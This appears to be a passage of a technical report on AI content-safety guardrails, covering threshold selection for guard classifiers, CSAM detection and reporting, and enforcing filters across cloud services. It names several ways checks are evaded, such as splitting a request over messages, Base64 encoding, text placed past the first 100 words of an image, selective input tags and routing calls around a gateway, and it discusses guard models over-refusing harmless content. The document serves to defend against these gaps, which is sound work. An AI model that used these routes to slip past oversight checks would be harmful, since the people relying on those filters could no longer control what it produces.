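Some models return only a few different scores, which makes precise thresholds impossible. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two general-purpose models for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. Temperature scaling didn't change which emails were flagged, because it stretched the spacing between those values without creating new ones.

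The researchers tried to keep the false-positive rate below 1%. They compared thresholds chosen on an ordinary labelled set with a conformal method, which ranks each new email against known harmless ones:

conformal value = (1 + number of harmless examples scoring at least as high) ÷ (number of harmless examples + 1)

The system flags an email if this value is 0.01 or less. With the study's 2,000 harmless examples, this happens when no more than 19 of them score as high as the new email.

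| Classifier | Recall, ordinary threshold | False positives | Recall, conformal threshold | False positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, trained for the task | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

The ordinary threshold for Claude produced four times as many false alarms as intended. The conformal method met the target for all three classifiers, but reduced GPT-4o's recall so much that the result would be useless for many purposes. Averaging three varied answers from GPT-4o produced a larger number of distinct scores and raised recall under the conformal method to 73.2%.

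The method guarantees an average false-positive rate only if the harmless examples resemble live traffic, and it doesn't guarantee any level of recall. The lowest false-positive rate it can guarantee with n harmless examples is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a company needs at least 999 examples for a rate of 0.1% and at least 99,999 for a rate of 0.001%.

### Why one threshold cannot serve everyone

Categories differ in how much harm errors cause and how often violations occur. Catching a sexual image of a real person justifies more false alarms than catching an insult. Adjusting a threshold cannot fix a check that measures the wrong thing. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) applied a toxicity classifier to conversations about biology, where dangerous requests are seldom rude, and chose thresholds that limited how many legitimate users were blocked. For the two models that could meet those limits, the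 classifier showed no selectivity between risk tiers at any selected threshold.

A model's scores can shift with the language. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test covering Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that two guard models had their highest F1 at a threshold of about 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. A company that used 0.5 everywhere would miss more harm in those languages, even with the same model and rules.

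A single threshold can also affect **user groups** differently. In Hu's tests, two of the models shown flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents. If a check regularly gives high scores to harmless statements about being gay, gay users will experience more over-refusal than others. A low overall false-positive rate can hide this, so the company should calculate the rate for each group it can lawfully and reliably identify.

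Products need different settings for the rules they may adjust. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a shared platform on which each deployment can choose its own sensitivity threshold. For severe violations, the central team should set a limit on the acceptable harm from a missed violation, then choose a score threshold for each product that meets that limit. Two products can need different thresholds to enforce the same standard because their traffic differs.

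Changing a guard's prompt can also change its errors, so a team that edits the prompt may have to choose the threshold again. Hu found that swapping the arbitrary letters assigned to "flag" and "do not flag" changed the main type of error in 4 of 12 tests, either from wrongly flagging content to missing violations or the reverse.

Separate thresholds require enough data for each group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) covers commands that AI agents send to software tools. It sets a threshold and a risk limit for each type of field in a command, and pools the types that it cannot certify individually. A company could pool rare languages in the same way, though it might then fail to notice a language in which the guardrail has unusually poor recall.

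### Choosing a threshold from real traffic

A company can estimate the effects of a threshold by labelling a sample of its own traffic:

1. Record the check's scores on real traffic before letting it act on them.
2. Draw a sample, choosing more items with high scores but giving every item a known chance of selection.
3. Have trained reviewers label the sample without seeing the scores.
4. Weight each item by the number of items it represents, and estimate the misses, false alarms and total cost at each possible threshold.
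5. Choose the threshold with the lowest cost and test it on a fresh sample.

A simple random sample would be nearly useless for rare violations. In the invented example, reviewers would have to label about 100,000 images to find one. Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest samples content more often if it has many views or a high risk score, then corrects for the unequal chances of selection. An item with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 items. A small minimum sampling weight ensures that low-scoring items can still be selected. Pinterest can also use the same sample to compare countries or parts of the product.

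Finding the violations a check has missed is much harder than counting its false alarms. If the first check in the example misses 5 violations among almost 10 million unflagged images, a random sample of 10,000 of them would contain 0.005 violations on average. Reviewers can examine more images just below the threshold, but this will not find violations that the check scores very low. The company therefore also needs a separate collection of known violations.

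Pinterest uses a multimodal language model to label its samples and checks it against human experts. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review alone. But for very rare violations, the model's false positives can far outnumber the real violations. If it wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless images, it will report about 10,000 violations a day when there are only 100. People should confirm every positive label in such a category. CSAM needs a different procedure for legal reasons.

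The best threshold also depends on the measure used to choose it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter on text prompts. F1 for detecting harmful prompts was highest at a threshold of 0.60, but a combined score for the whole system's decisions to answer or refuse was highest at 0.74. As the threshold rose, the system answered few additional harmful prompts from one benchmark but many more from another. A team that used only the easier benchmark would think its choice of threshold hardly mattered.

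### How many examples a claim needs

Suppose a company tests its check on n violating examples and it catches them all. The true miss rate may still be above zero. If it is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent examples is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%. Because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − m) is close to −m when m is small, the result is:

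m ≈ 3 ÷ n

A perfect result on 100 examples shows only that the miss rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 examples with no misses. If the check misses one, the company needs about 4,700.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at the lowest score that a classifier gave to any of 100 harmful texts, so the classifier catches all 100. The paper is right to limit its "zero-miss" claim to those texts, because the miss rate on new texts of the same kind could still be about 3%.

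The 3,000 examples have to be independent and representative of the content the company's claim covers. A hundred rewordings of each of 30 prompts do not count as 3,000 independent examples. Each claim also needs its own 3,000 examples, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% for each combination of five categories and twelve languages would take about 180,000. The hypothetical company's traffic contains only 3,000 violations a month, and nobody knows where the missed ones are.

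Most organisations will not have that much material for severe violations, so they should make weaker claims. "No misses in 300 examples, so the miss rate is probably below 1%" is more useful to an auditor than "100% recall". Even this claim does not cover content from attackers, who deliberately search for content unlike the examples.

### Who should bear the cost of mistakes

The two-check design in the invented example would wrongly block about 3.6 million fewer pictures a year than the first check alone, but it would let through about 690 more severe violations. No formula can determine how many wrongly blocked birthday cards are as bad as one sexual image of a real woman circulated without her consent.

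Those who would protect potential victims first can point out that the woman may never have used the product, had no say in its rules and may never be able to undo the harm. *SafeHarbor* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, adopts a "zero-tolerance principle" and puts preventing harmful leaks before efficiency. Literal zero tolerance would mean blocking everything, though, and the paper's chosen settings allow leakage of up to 0.5%. Under those settings, 23–25% of harmless requests skip further checks. Reducing leakage to almost zero would have lowered that share to about 10%.

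The interests of wrongly blocked users also matter, since most have done nothing wrong and there are far more of them. Hu notes that too many flags silence users and overwhelm human reviewers, who then have less time for real violations. The same people may also be blocked repeatedly, such as artists, sex educators or abuse survivors describing what happened to them. Bista and colleagues start by limiting false alarms, although they acknowledge that this is not a complete safety solution.

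For severe violations, protecting potential victims matters more than sparing a user the loss of a picture. This changes if a flag leads to a suspended account or an accusation of a crime. If wrongly suspending someone is as bad as failing to suspend a real offender, the threshold for suspension is a 50% probability of a violation. Only 48% of the flags that pass both checks are correct, so they fall just short. A company can therefore block pictures at a low probability but require much stronger evidence, including human review, before it punishes anyone.

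The company is a poor judge of the balance. Blocked users complain or cancel their subscriptions, but people in abusive images are often not customers and may not know which product made them. A company that sets the ratio from its own losses will probably give missed violations too little weight until one becomes a scandal. The policy owner should write down the ratio for each category and ask people from both affected groups to challenge it.

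## Detecting and reporting child sexual abuse images

In the United States, an online service that becomes aware of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit whose CyberTipline collects such reports and makes them available to the police. Possessing the images is a crime in most countries, so a company cannot collect, label and share them as it would other training data. It therefore needs a separate process for CSAM, with its own detection tools, trained reviewers and records.

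### One upload, from detection to report

Suppose someone uploads an abuse photograph to an image editor and asks for a change. The product holds the request while the photograph goes through the first two of these steps, and refuses it if either check flags the file:

1. Software compares a fingerprint of the photograph with fingerprints of known CSAM.
2. If nothing matches, a classifier estimates how likely the photograph is to be CSAM that nobody has catalogued.
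3. A trained reviewer examines the flagged file and decides whether it is apparent CSAM.
4. The company suspends or bans the account.
5. The company reports the file and the user to NCMEC, or to the equivalent hotline in another country, and keeps the records that the police may ask for.

A newly generated picture goes through the same steps, but the first step will almost never find a match. Products that only read images also need the process. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), some users upload CSAM to ChatGPT and ask for a detailed description of it, and others upload it as part of a sexual role-play.

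A report is useful only if the police can act on it. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends that reports include details such as IP addresses and device identifiers, which help establish jurisdiction and identify the suspect. When there is evidence that a child is still being abused, OpenAI's staff investigate further and send NCMEC a supplementary report for priority handling.

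Identifying the user is harder when one company's app runs on another company's model, because the model's owner may see only the app's account. OpenAI asks developers to send a stable code for each user with every request, made by hashing the user's email address or username. If someone then uploads CSAM, OpenAI can tell the developer which user did it instead of cutting off the whole app. A company with many products needs a similar code that works across all of them, or a person banned from one product can carry on in another.

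The response to a first offence varies. In 2025 OpenAI said that it banned and reported any user who tried to generate or upload CSAM. *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a milder response, added in November 2026, to some attempts to find such material. In these cases ChatGPT removes the conversation, pauses access for 24 hours and shows a warning that directs the person to specialist help. After repeated violations, OpenAI can close the account and report the person to the authorities. A company that copies this approach should hide the conversation from the user but keep any evidence it may need for a report.

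The number of reports a company makes is a poor measure of how safe its products are. Runway, which makes AI video tools, describes a process much like the one above in *Our Approach to Child Safety* and says it made 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025. A company with worse detection would have reported fewer. ROOST, an organisation that develops free safety software, makes the same point about national figures in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). It says a small group of companies sends the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered services report too little or nothing.

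### How a perceptual hash survives resizing

An ordinary file hash is a short code that changes completely if a single pixel changes, so anyone could avoid a match by saving the picture again. A perceptual hash describes roughly what the picture looks like. In a simple version, software shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. The hash is this string of 64 digits.

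Resizing the original hardly affects this grid, because each square still averages the same part of the scene. Compression mostly alters fine detail, which the averaging removes. A few squares with values close to the average may flip between 0 and 1, so the software counts the positions at which two hashes differ and treats a small number of differences as a match.

The limit on that number matters because a large service makes many comparisons. Suppose the software accepts up to 5 differences out of 64. If the digits of unrelated pictures were random, two of them would match by accident about once in 2.2 trillion comparisons. A company that compares 10 million images a day with a list of a million hashes makes 10 trillion comparisons, so it would get four or five false matches daily. Real pictures would produce more, because many share a layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground. Practical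 systems reduce the problem by using longer hashes, such as the 256-digit hashes of PDQ, which Meta developed.

Perceptual hashing can also fail to match a copy that has been heavily cropped or mirrored, because these changes move parts of the scene into different squares. Allowing more differences between hashes catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

Hash matching also can't find images missing from the list, which contains only images that someone has already found and verified. A newly taken photograph has no hash on file. Neither does a newly generated image, because an image generator produces a new arrangement of light and dark each time. NCMEC keeps a separate list for AI-generated CSAM, so hash matching can stop copies of a generated image after its first discovery. However, the output check on an image generator relies almost entirely on a classifier.

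### OpenAI's classifier for new material

OpenAI released such a classifier on 16 November 2026. It gives each image a risk score, which reviewers can use to decide what to examine first. NCMEC helped train and evaluate it, using access-controlled data from past cases.

The classifier is free, but only for organisations that OpenAI has vetted. According to ROOST, they must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* adds that OpenAI will not offer it to individual developers who lack training in reviewing such material. The restriction probably also makes the tool harder to abuse, since someone with unlimited access could alter images until the classifier stopped flagging them.

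A separate signal indicates whether suspected CSAM may be AI-generated. OpenAI says no other broadly available classifier provides this signal. It could help investigators identify the images most likely to show a child who needs rescuing. A company should not use the signal to dismiss a case, because it can be wrong and because an offender can make a synthetic image from a photograph of a real child.

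OpenAI estimated from a test on user uploads that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, and The Indian Express (2026) both apply the 48% to all flagged images, as does Newsroom America. UA.News, citing The Hill, applies it only to images that the tool flags wrongly. The difference affects how much the classifier has improved. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive:

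| | Flags | Abusive | Precision | Improvement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old tool | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% | |
| New tool, 48% fewer flags | 520 | 200 | 38.5% | 1.9 times |
| New tool, 48% fewer false flags | 616 | 200 | 32.5% | 1.6 times |

The 48% cut most likely refers to all flags, not only false ones. Cutting all flags by 48% would raise precision by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9, whatever the old tool's precision was. This matches OpenAI's statement that flagged images were "about twice as likely" to contain abuse. Cutting only false flags by 48% would raise precision by nearly that much only if almost everything the old tool flagged was harmless.

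The new classifier could still miss many images even though it found as many as the other tool. Both tools might have missed the same images, and a count of confirmed flags does not measure those misses. The comparison also provides little evidence about competing products. In September 2025, OpenAI was using a classifier from Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-safety technology, but the accounts of the 2026 test do not name the tool that OpenAI compared with its own.

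Newsroom America reports further results from three early users. At fal, which runs image and video models for other companies, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* says the images came from a live product. Precision across all of fal's flags could be much lower, because the 72% figure excludes images with middling scores. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These results measure different things on different material, so a company should not average them or expect to reproduce them.

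### The children it misses most often

Alongside the classifier, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how well it performs and where it fails. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. Customers of other tools often get much less information. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* notes that engineers typically cannot tell which detection method a vendor uses or how often the product misses AI-generated CSAM.

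The card's most troubling result is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children or adults, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. The classifier therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged as showing Black people and 10% to 15% of the rest. If the test images resemble real ones, victims in the first group of images would be roughly two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected.

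A company that uses the classifier cannot easily correct this by adjusting the threshold. Lowering the threshold for every image would cause more false alarms, and lowering it for one group would require software to guess a child's race. The better remedy is more representative training data, which OpenAI has to obtain through organisations such as NCMEC. Rodriguez and colleagues also criticise the labels, because US racial categories do not measure physical appearance.

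They still see publication as progress, since no other developer has released comparable figures and similar gaps may exist elsewhere. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, OpenAI's launch partner, but the argument doesn't rely on her being independent, because a customer that knows about a weakness can add extra checks for it.

ROOST summarises the card's other reasons for caution. The classifier does worse on images of the youngest children. OpenAI has not tested it on video, so the evaluation does not show how well it works on individual frames. Its precision may also be very different on live traffic, where abusive images are far rarer than in the evaluation. OpenAI wants shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

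Some companies avoid the need for abuse images by combining two ordinary classifiers, one for sexual content and one for apparent age. But an image can be abusive without looking like ordinary pornography, and the errors of the two classifiers combine. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examined three general nudity classifiers and found that they misjudged pictures of younger people more often. They also wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. Combined classifiers may be useful for blocking images, where a company can tolerate some mistakes, but they are weak grounds for reporting someone.

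### Tools that smaller firms can share

Few companies need to build these systems themselves. Hash matching requires both a matching method and a list of known hashes, and some suppliers provide only one of them. A developer who installs PDQ without obtaining a list has nothing to match against. The main tools also cover different parts of the process:

| Tool | Supplier | What it does |
|---|---|---|
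| PhotoDNA | Microsoft | Matches known images |
| PDQ | Meta | Matches known images, given a hash list |
| Safer | Thorn | Matches known images and videos, and classifies new ones |
| Content Safety API | Google | Ranks new images and videos for review |
| Coop | ROOST | Manages review, appeals and reports to NCMEC |

The Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, offers eligible companies a sublicence for PhotoDNA through a free programme. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation runs a matching service for small firms that needs little technical skill. Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* advertises a version of Safer that companies can host themselves, so they share less user data with the supplier.

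A small developer may obtain a good classifier but still have no system in which trained staff can examine its flags, record their decisions and send reports. ROOST's Coop is free software for these tasks that a company runs on its own servers. ROOST has connected it to hash matching, Google's classifier and now OpenAI's. It describes Coop as the only free tool that offers both review and reporting, both of which OpenAI requires of applicants. A company still needs reviewers, and their pay and training may cost a small firm more than the tools.

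Coop also shows a model card for every detection tool connected to it, with empty fields where the supplier has disclosed nothing. This puts some pressure on suppliers who do not publish results.

### What the large developers have disclosed

Large developers have made broader promises under Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which commit them to keeping CSAM out of training data, testing models for child-safety risks and maintaining protections after release. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) is the first annual progress report to cover Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The companies described their own work, and Thorn did not audit them. Five of the eight relied at least partly on reports they had already published.

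The entries on training data show that companies interpret the same promise differently. Google said that in 2025 it found several instances of CSAM while preparing training data and reported them to NCMEC. Anthropic, which had released no models that generate images, was still setting up hash matching for its training data. Meta filtered all its datasets except those that people had fully reviewed and those from platforms it judged to have adequate protections. The second exception relies on other companies' screening, and Meta's criteria for it include what a platform publicly claims to do.

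Mistral AI used classifiers to remove all nudity before training, so its staff did not have to sort legal from illegal pictures. It declined to say how accurate the classifiers were. Without such figures, outsiders can learn from the report which precautions a company says it takes, but not how much abuse material gets past them.

Portnoff and Simpson report that the companies also promised to address the risk of including adult sexual images and ordinary pictures of children in the same training set, because models can combine things they learned separately. Metaphysic, a smaller firm that makes video effects for film studios, tries to keep the two apart with automated tools. It reported that the tools were about 95% accurate at detecting sexual content and less accurate at estimating age.

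### Why the law makes testing difficult

For most harms, a company can test an image generator by sending it hostile prompts and counting the violating images. Doing this for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) could create illegal images. OpenAI stated in 2025 that US law prohibits testing models with CSAM, even if it is simulated. Testing is therefore most restricted for one of the most serious types of failure, while companies face growing duties to prevent such images, including an EU ban that applies from December 2026.

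In November 2025, the UK government proposed an exception through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill, which would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations to test whether models can produce CSAM. Limiting testing to approved people under set conditions is safer than a general exemption, which offenders could try to exploit. Before testing, a company must confirm that the power is in force and that it holds an authorisation. A British authorisation would not protect staff who handled the results in another country.

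OpenAI supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, that it said would give companies clear protection for responsible reporting and for work to detect and reduce AI-generated CSAM. Even if the bill became law, a state statute could not protect a company from federal prosecution, so it would be a weaker safeguard for testers than a national authorisation scheme.

Without authorisation, a company can still test parts of the process:

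- Put the hashes of harmless photographs on a test list, then check that the product blocks resized copies and opens a case for review.
- Send written requests through the input check with the generator disconnected, after taking legal advice on the wording.
- Ask an organisation that lawfully holds the images, such as NCMEC, to evaluate a classifier and return only the scores.

None of these tests measures how often the generator would produce CSAM if the input check failed, so a company that has run no others should not claim a miss rate for the whole product.

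### Protecting the people who review the images

Reviewers have to look at material that can cause lasting psychological harm, and better classifiers protect them less than the gain in precision suggests. In the example above, the new tool cuts the number of flagged images from 1,000 to 520, but both sets include the same 200 abusive images. Reviewers save time but see just as much abuse, with fewer harmless images in between. If a manager then had each reviewer check as many images per day as before, their daily exposure to abuse would nearly double.

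Quotas should therefore depend on how much abuse a reviewer sees as well as on the number of files. Review software can show images small, blurred or without colour until the reviewer needs more detail. It can also group near-identical files, so that one decision covers many copies. With reliable hash matching, reviewers don't have to keep viewing images that specialists have already verified. OpenAI recommends training, support and a well-being programme for reviewers, and says that support teams and on-call engineers also need to know the procedure. An engineer who opens a failed file to investigate an error may see abuse without any preparation.

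Reporting every hash match without human review would spare reviewers further, but even with a good list, an accidental match or a mistaken entry could then lead directly to an accusation. Runway has people review everything its systems flag.

### When the flag is wrong

People falsely accused of child abuse can lose their reputation, job or contact with their children. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google did not restore the account, and he lost years of emails and photographs. The classifier had correctly recognised a naked child but could not determine why the father took the picture.

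The early results from OpenAI's classifier are also a reason not to punish users automatically. Even among high-confidence flags, reviewers at fal did not confirm 28% as new CSAM, though some of those images may have been known CSAM or have broken other rules. At invideo AI, three in four flagged cases did not end in a ban, so banning every flagged user would have punished many people whom the company's own reviewers decided not to ban.

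A company can instead refuse the request at once, briefly pause the account and send the case to a reviewer before deciding whether to ban the user. Reviewers should first take cases that suggest a child is in immediate danger. The report to NCMEC should separate what the reviewer saw from what the software inferred, including any signal that the image is AI-generated.

This order may give a guilty user a few more hours to delete evidence or open another account. Pausing access and preserving the records reduces that risk without treating the flag as proof. US law requires companies to report *apparent* CSAM, so a reviewer does not have to be certain that a crime took place. But companies should let banned users appeal to someone other than the original reviewer, and if an appeal succeeds, they should restore the account and send NCMEC a correction.

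## Applying the same checks across many products

A guardrail protects only the traffic that passes through it, so a company with several products has to decide where to put its checks as well as how accurate they need to be. It can rely on the model provider's service, run a gateway, give every team a code library, or let each team build checks into its own product.

### Four places to enforce a policy

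| Place | Traffic it covers | Who can switch it off | If a team goes round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's service | Every call to that provider's models | The provider, and customers where it lets them | The team uses another provider or its own model, and the check never runs |
| Company gateway | Calls to any model that go through the gateway | The central team | The team calls a provider directly, and only the provider's checks apply |
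| Code library | Whatever the product passes to it | The product team | The product works as before, and nobody gets a warning |
| The product itself | Everything in that product, including account details | The product team | Another product or interface gives access to the same model without the check |

The provider's checks need little work from product teams and are hard to avoid while the company stays with that provider. But they enforce the provider's policy, which may differ from the company's.

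A gateway can apply one policy to several providers. To stop teams from bypassing it, the central team can keep the providers' access keys inside the gateway and block direct connections to the providers from the company's network. A product that tries to bypass the gateway then gets no answer, which is much safer than getting an unchecked one.

A library avoids the extra network trip and can work in an app that runs offline. But forty products may end up running many different versions of it, and a developer who turns off the check while fixing a bug may forget to turn it back on.

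Checks inside the product can use the most information, such as the account holder's age and the user's last ten edits. A gateway has those facts only if the product sends them. Most companies would probably do best to enforce rules on severe violations at the gateway and context-dependent rules in the product.

### One company with three products

Suppose a company has a chatbot, an image editor and a voice agent that answers customer calls. The chatbot uses a rented model and streams its replies. The image editor runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the company's own servers. The voice agent turns the caller's speech into text, sends the text to a rented model and reads the reply aloud.

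The company puts one gateway in front of all three models. Each request carries the product's name, a code for the user and a note of whether the account belongs to an adult. The gateway then treats the products differently:

- **Chatbot:** it checks the user's message, then checks the reply with a short delay.
- **Image editor:** it checks the photograph and the instruction together, then compares the finished picture with the original photograph.
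- **Voice agent:** it checks the transcript of the caller's words and the written reply, before the software turns that reply into speech.

All three products use the same rule on sexual images of real people, although the voice agent will rarely need it. The gateway never receives the caller's voice, so it cannot detect a threatening tone. If the team switches to a model that takes in and produces speech directly, there will be no transcript to check unless the gateway makes one.

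Suppose the voice team gets more calls than it expected and sends the extra ones directly to a second provider, using an API key that a manager bought on a company card. The second provider may stop some violations, but the company's gateway neither applies its own rules to these calls nor records them. Callers notice nothing, and the central team may learn of the calls only from an invoice.

The image editor is even easier to misuse in this way, because a developer can send requests to the company's own servers without buying anything. The central team should set those servers to accept requests only from the gateway.

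### What four cloud services check

The company could rent much of this protection. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out foundation models through Amazon Bedrock. Its *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six kinds of filter for these models, including ones for harmful content, banned topics and personal information. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes classifiers for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. The same classifiers power the guardrails in Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI products.

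Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a screening service for models hosted on Google's cloud or elsewhere. *Guardrails*, from the network company Cloudflare, describes something closer to the gateway in the example, a proxy that intercepts traffic between an application and model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Service | Content it checks | What customers can adjust | What stays fixed |
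|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails | Text, and images if switched on | Strength for each category, including none | The version that a central team enforces on other accounts |
| Azure AI Content Safety, in Foundry | Text and images | Severity threshold for each category | Filters stay on unless Microsoft approves their removal |
| Model Armor | Text, text in documents, and single images | Confidence level for each category; log or block | The CSAM filter |
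| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Text | Prompts, replies or both; block or flag each category | Nothing, since customers can disable the feature |

None of these services could fully protect the voice agent by checking audio alone, so the company would have to send transcripts. Model Armor does not support audio or video, and Microsoft excludes prompts and replies processed by audio models such as Whisper. AWS describes a call centre that uses Bedrock Guardrails, but only to remove personal information from conversation summaries, which is much easier than judging a live call.

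The checks have more gaps when applied to the image editor. Cloudflare checks the web address of a generated picture but does not fetch the picture. Model Armor does not accept text and an image in the same request, so the company would have to screen "make the dress transparent" and the photograph separately, and each could pass.

Bedrock accepts text and images together, but according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, it evaluates only the first 100 words of any text inside an image. Someone who requested an infographic on making a toxin could therefore receive the dangerous steps if they appeared after the first 100 words. Bedrock also has a fixed default limit of 25 images a second, and a company generating 10 million images a day would average about 116 a second.

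A general content filter cannot replace the separate process for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Microsoft tells customers that they cannot use Azure AI Content Safety to detect illegal child exploitation images. Google's filter for references to CSAM is on by default, but it covers only the traffic a company sends to Model Armor.

Model Armor's main limitation for the chatbot is that it checks each message without the earlier conversation. Someone who spreads a question about weapons over ten messages may never send one that looks dangerous. Model Armor also does not decode text disguised with a simple encoding such as Base64.

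Cloudflare enforces its checks on prompts whichever of its addresses a chatbot uses, but its handling of replies depends on the address. If the chatbot streams replies through the general programming interface, Cloudflare checks each reply and logs the result, but the user still receives the whole reply. If the chatbot uses the gateway address, Cloudflare holds each reply until the check is complete, so it no longer streams. A developer who changed only the address could therefore turn a check that blocks replies into one that only logs the result.

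Cloudflare handles outages more strictly. If a customer has set any category to "block" and the guard model does not respond, Cloudflare blocks the request, according to its *Usage considerations*. But Cloudflare's *Supported model types* says that when the gateway cannot identify the type of model, it checks only the prompt. The company deploying the models should test how the gateway handles any unusual model before relying on these checks.

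### The same setting can mean different things

Companies that use several clouds cannot simply copy their filter settings from one to another. "High" blocks the most content in Bedrock but the least in Model Armor, where it flags only content that is almost certainly a violation. A company that copied "sexual: high" from Bedrock to Model Armor would weaken its protection while appearing to keep the same policy.

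Microsoft's thresholds are based on severity instead of certainty. "High" flags only the most severe content, but Microsoft's documentation contradicts this by also labelling it "most restrictive". An engineer who trusted the label could loosen a filter while trying to tighten it. A company's written rule should state the intended result, and engineers should send the same test items through each service to check that they get it.

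Image screening also varies by region. AWS's image filter covers six categories in four regions, including Frankfurt and Tokyo. In others, such as London and Ireland, it covers only four, and those are in preview. Model Armor screens images only in its US and EU multi-regions and returns a failure code elsewhere. If the image editor's software treats that code as "no violation found", it will let unscreened images through.

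### When central and local settings conflict

When a central team's setting differs from a product team's, the central team needs to know which one applies, and the cloud services handle this in incompatible ways.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a feature that lets a company enforce one guardrail on every account in its organisation. Where settings differ, the stricter one applies. AWS advertises that Bedrock Guardrails blocks "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content, but this figure is little help in choosing a threshold because it is a best case and combines all categories.

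AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains how to apply one guardrail across many accounts. An administrator creates the guardrail, saves it as a numbered version that other accounts cannot edit, and attaches it to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account. Bedrock then applies it to every model call from those accounts. If an account and an individual request also have guardrails, all three run, and the most restrictive control takes precedence. The administrator has to create the guardrail separately in every region.

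Under this arrangement, developers can still tag part of a prompt so that Bedrock checks only that part, for example to skip a long document that the company wrote itself. A product team could therefore tag one harmless sentence and leave the rest unchecked. Administrators can prevent this by setting Bedrock to ignore input tags, but the sample policy in AWS's instructions is set to honour them, so an administrator who copied it would leave the loophole open. AWS's *SelectiveContentGuarding* describes a similar choice between selective and comprehensive checking of user messages and system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model.

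Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains that an organisation can set minimum filters, called floor settings, and that teams cannot create a filter template less strict than the floor. But Google gives priority to the local setting, so a project can replace the inherited floor with its own or disable it. The central team can stop product teams from doing this by denying them permission to change floor settings.

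On Microsoft Foundry, the guardrail on an agent (a model that can use software tools) completely replaces the guardrail on the underlying model. If the central team protects a model and a product team builds an agent with weaker settings, the weaker settings apply. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail checks user input and final output for violence, but not the data passing between the agent and its tools.

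Microsoft also lets a company require minimum guardrails across its cloud subscription. The system scans deployments and reports those that fall short. One built-in policy on filtering replies can be set only to "Audit" or "Disabled". An audit can reveal a product without adequate filters, but it does not stop people from using that product before someone fixes it.

For severe violations, Bedrock's rule is the safest of these because product teams can add protection but not remove it. For other categories, Google's approach may suit a company whose products have little in common.

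### Adjustable filters above fixed protections

In a simple version of this arrangement, the workplace messaging service Slack lets each customer's administrators choose one of three settings for the content filters on its AI features. "Default" is meant to block prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity. "Maximum" also aims to block attempts to profile individual employees, for example by performance. "None" removes these filters, which can help a security team that needs to search for information about attacks.

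Slack keeps its other protections under "None", including filtering links to prevent phishing, checking the format of answers and giving the model explicit safety instructions. The underlying models' own safety measures also remain active.

However, most of the fixed protections cover different risks from the adjustable ones. A link filter will not catch a violent threat, so a customer who chooses "None" depends on the model's own safeguards and Slack's instructions to it. This may be acceptable for a workplace assistant, but not for an image generator.

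Microsoft's Copilot Chat lets individual users turn off harmful-content protection during a conversation, for example to summarise offensive material, but only if an administrator allows it. Microsoft says the setting does not affect images. Treating text and images differently makes sense, because people often need to analyse disturbing text at work, but few need an assistant to generate disturbing pictures.

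### Grok's edited photographs

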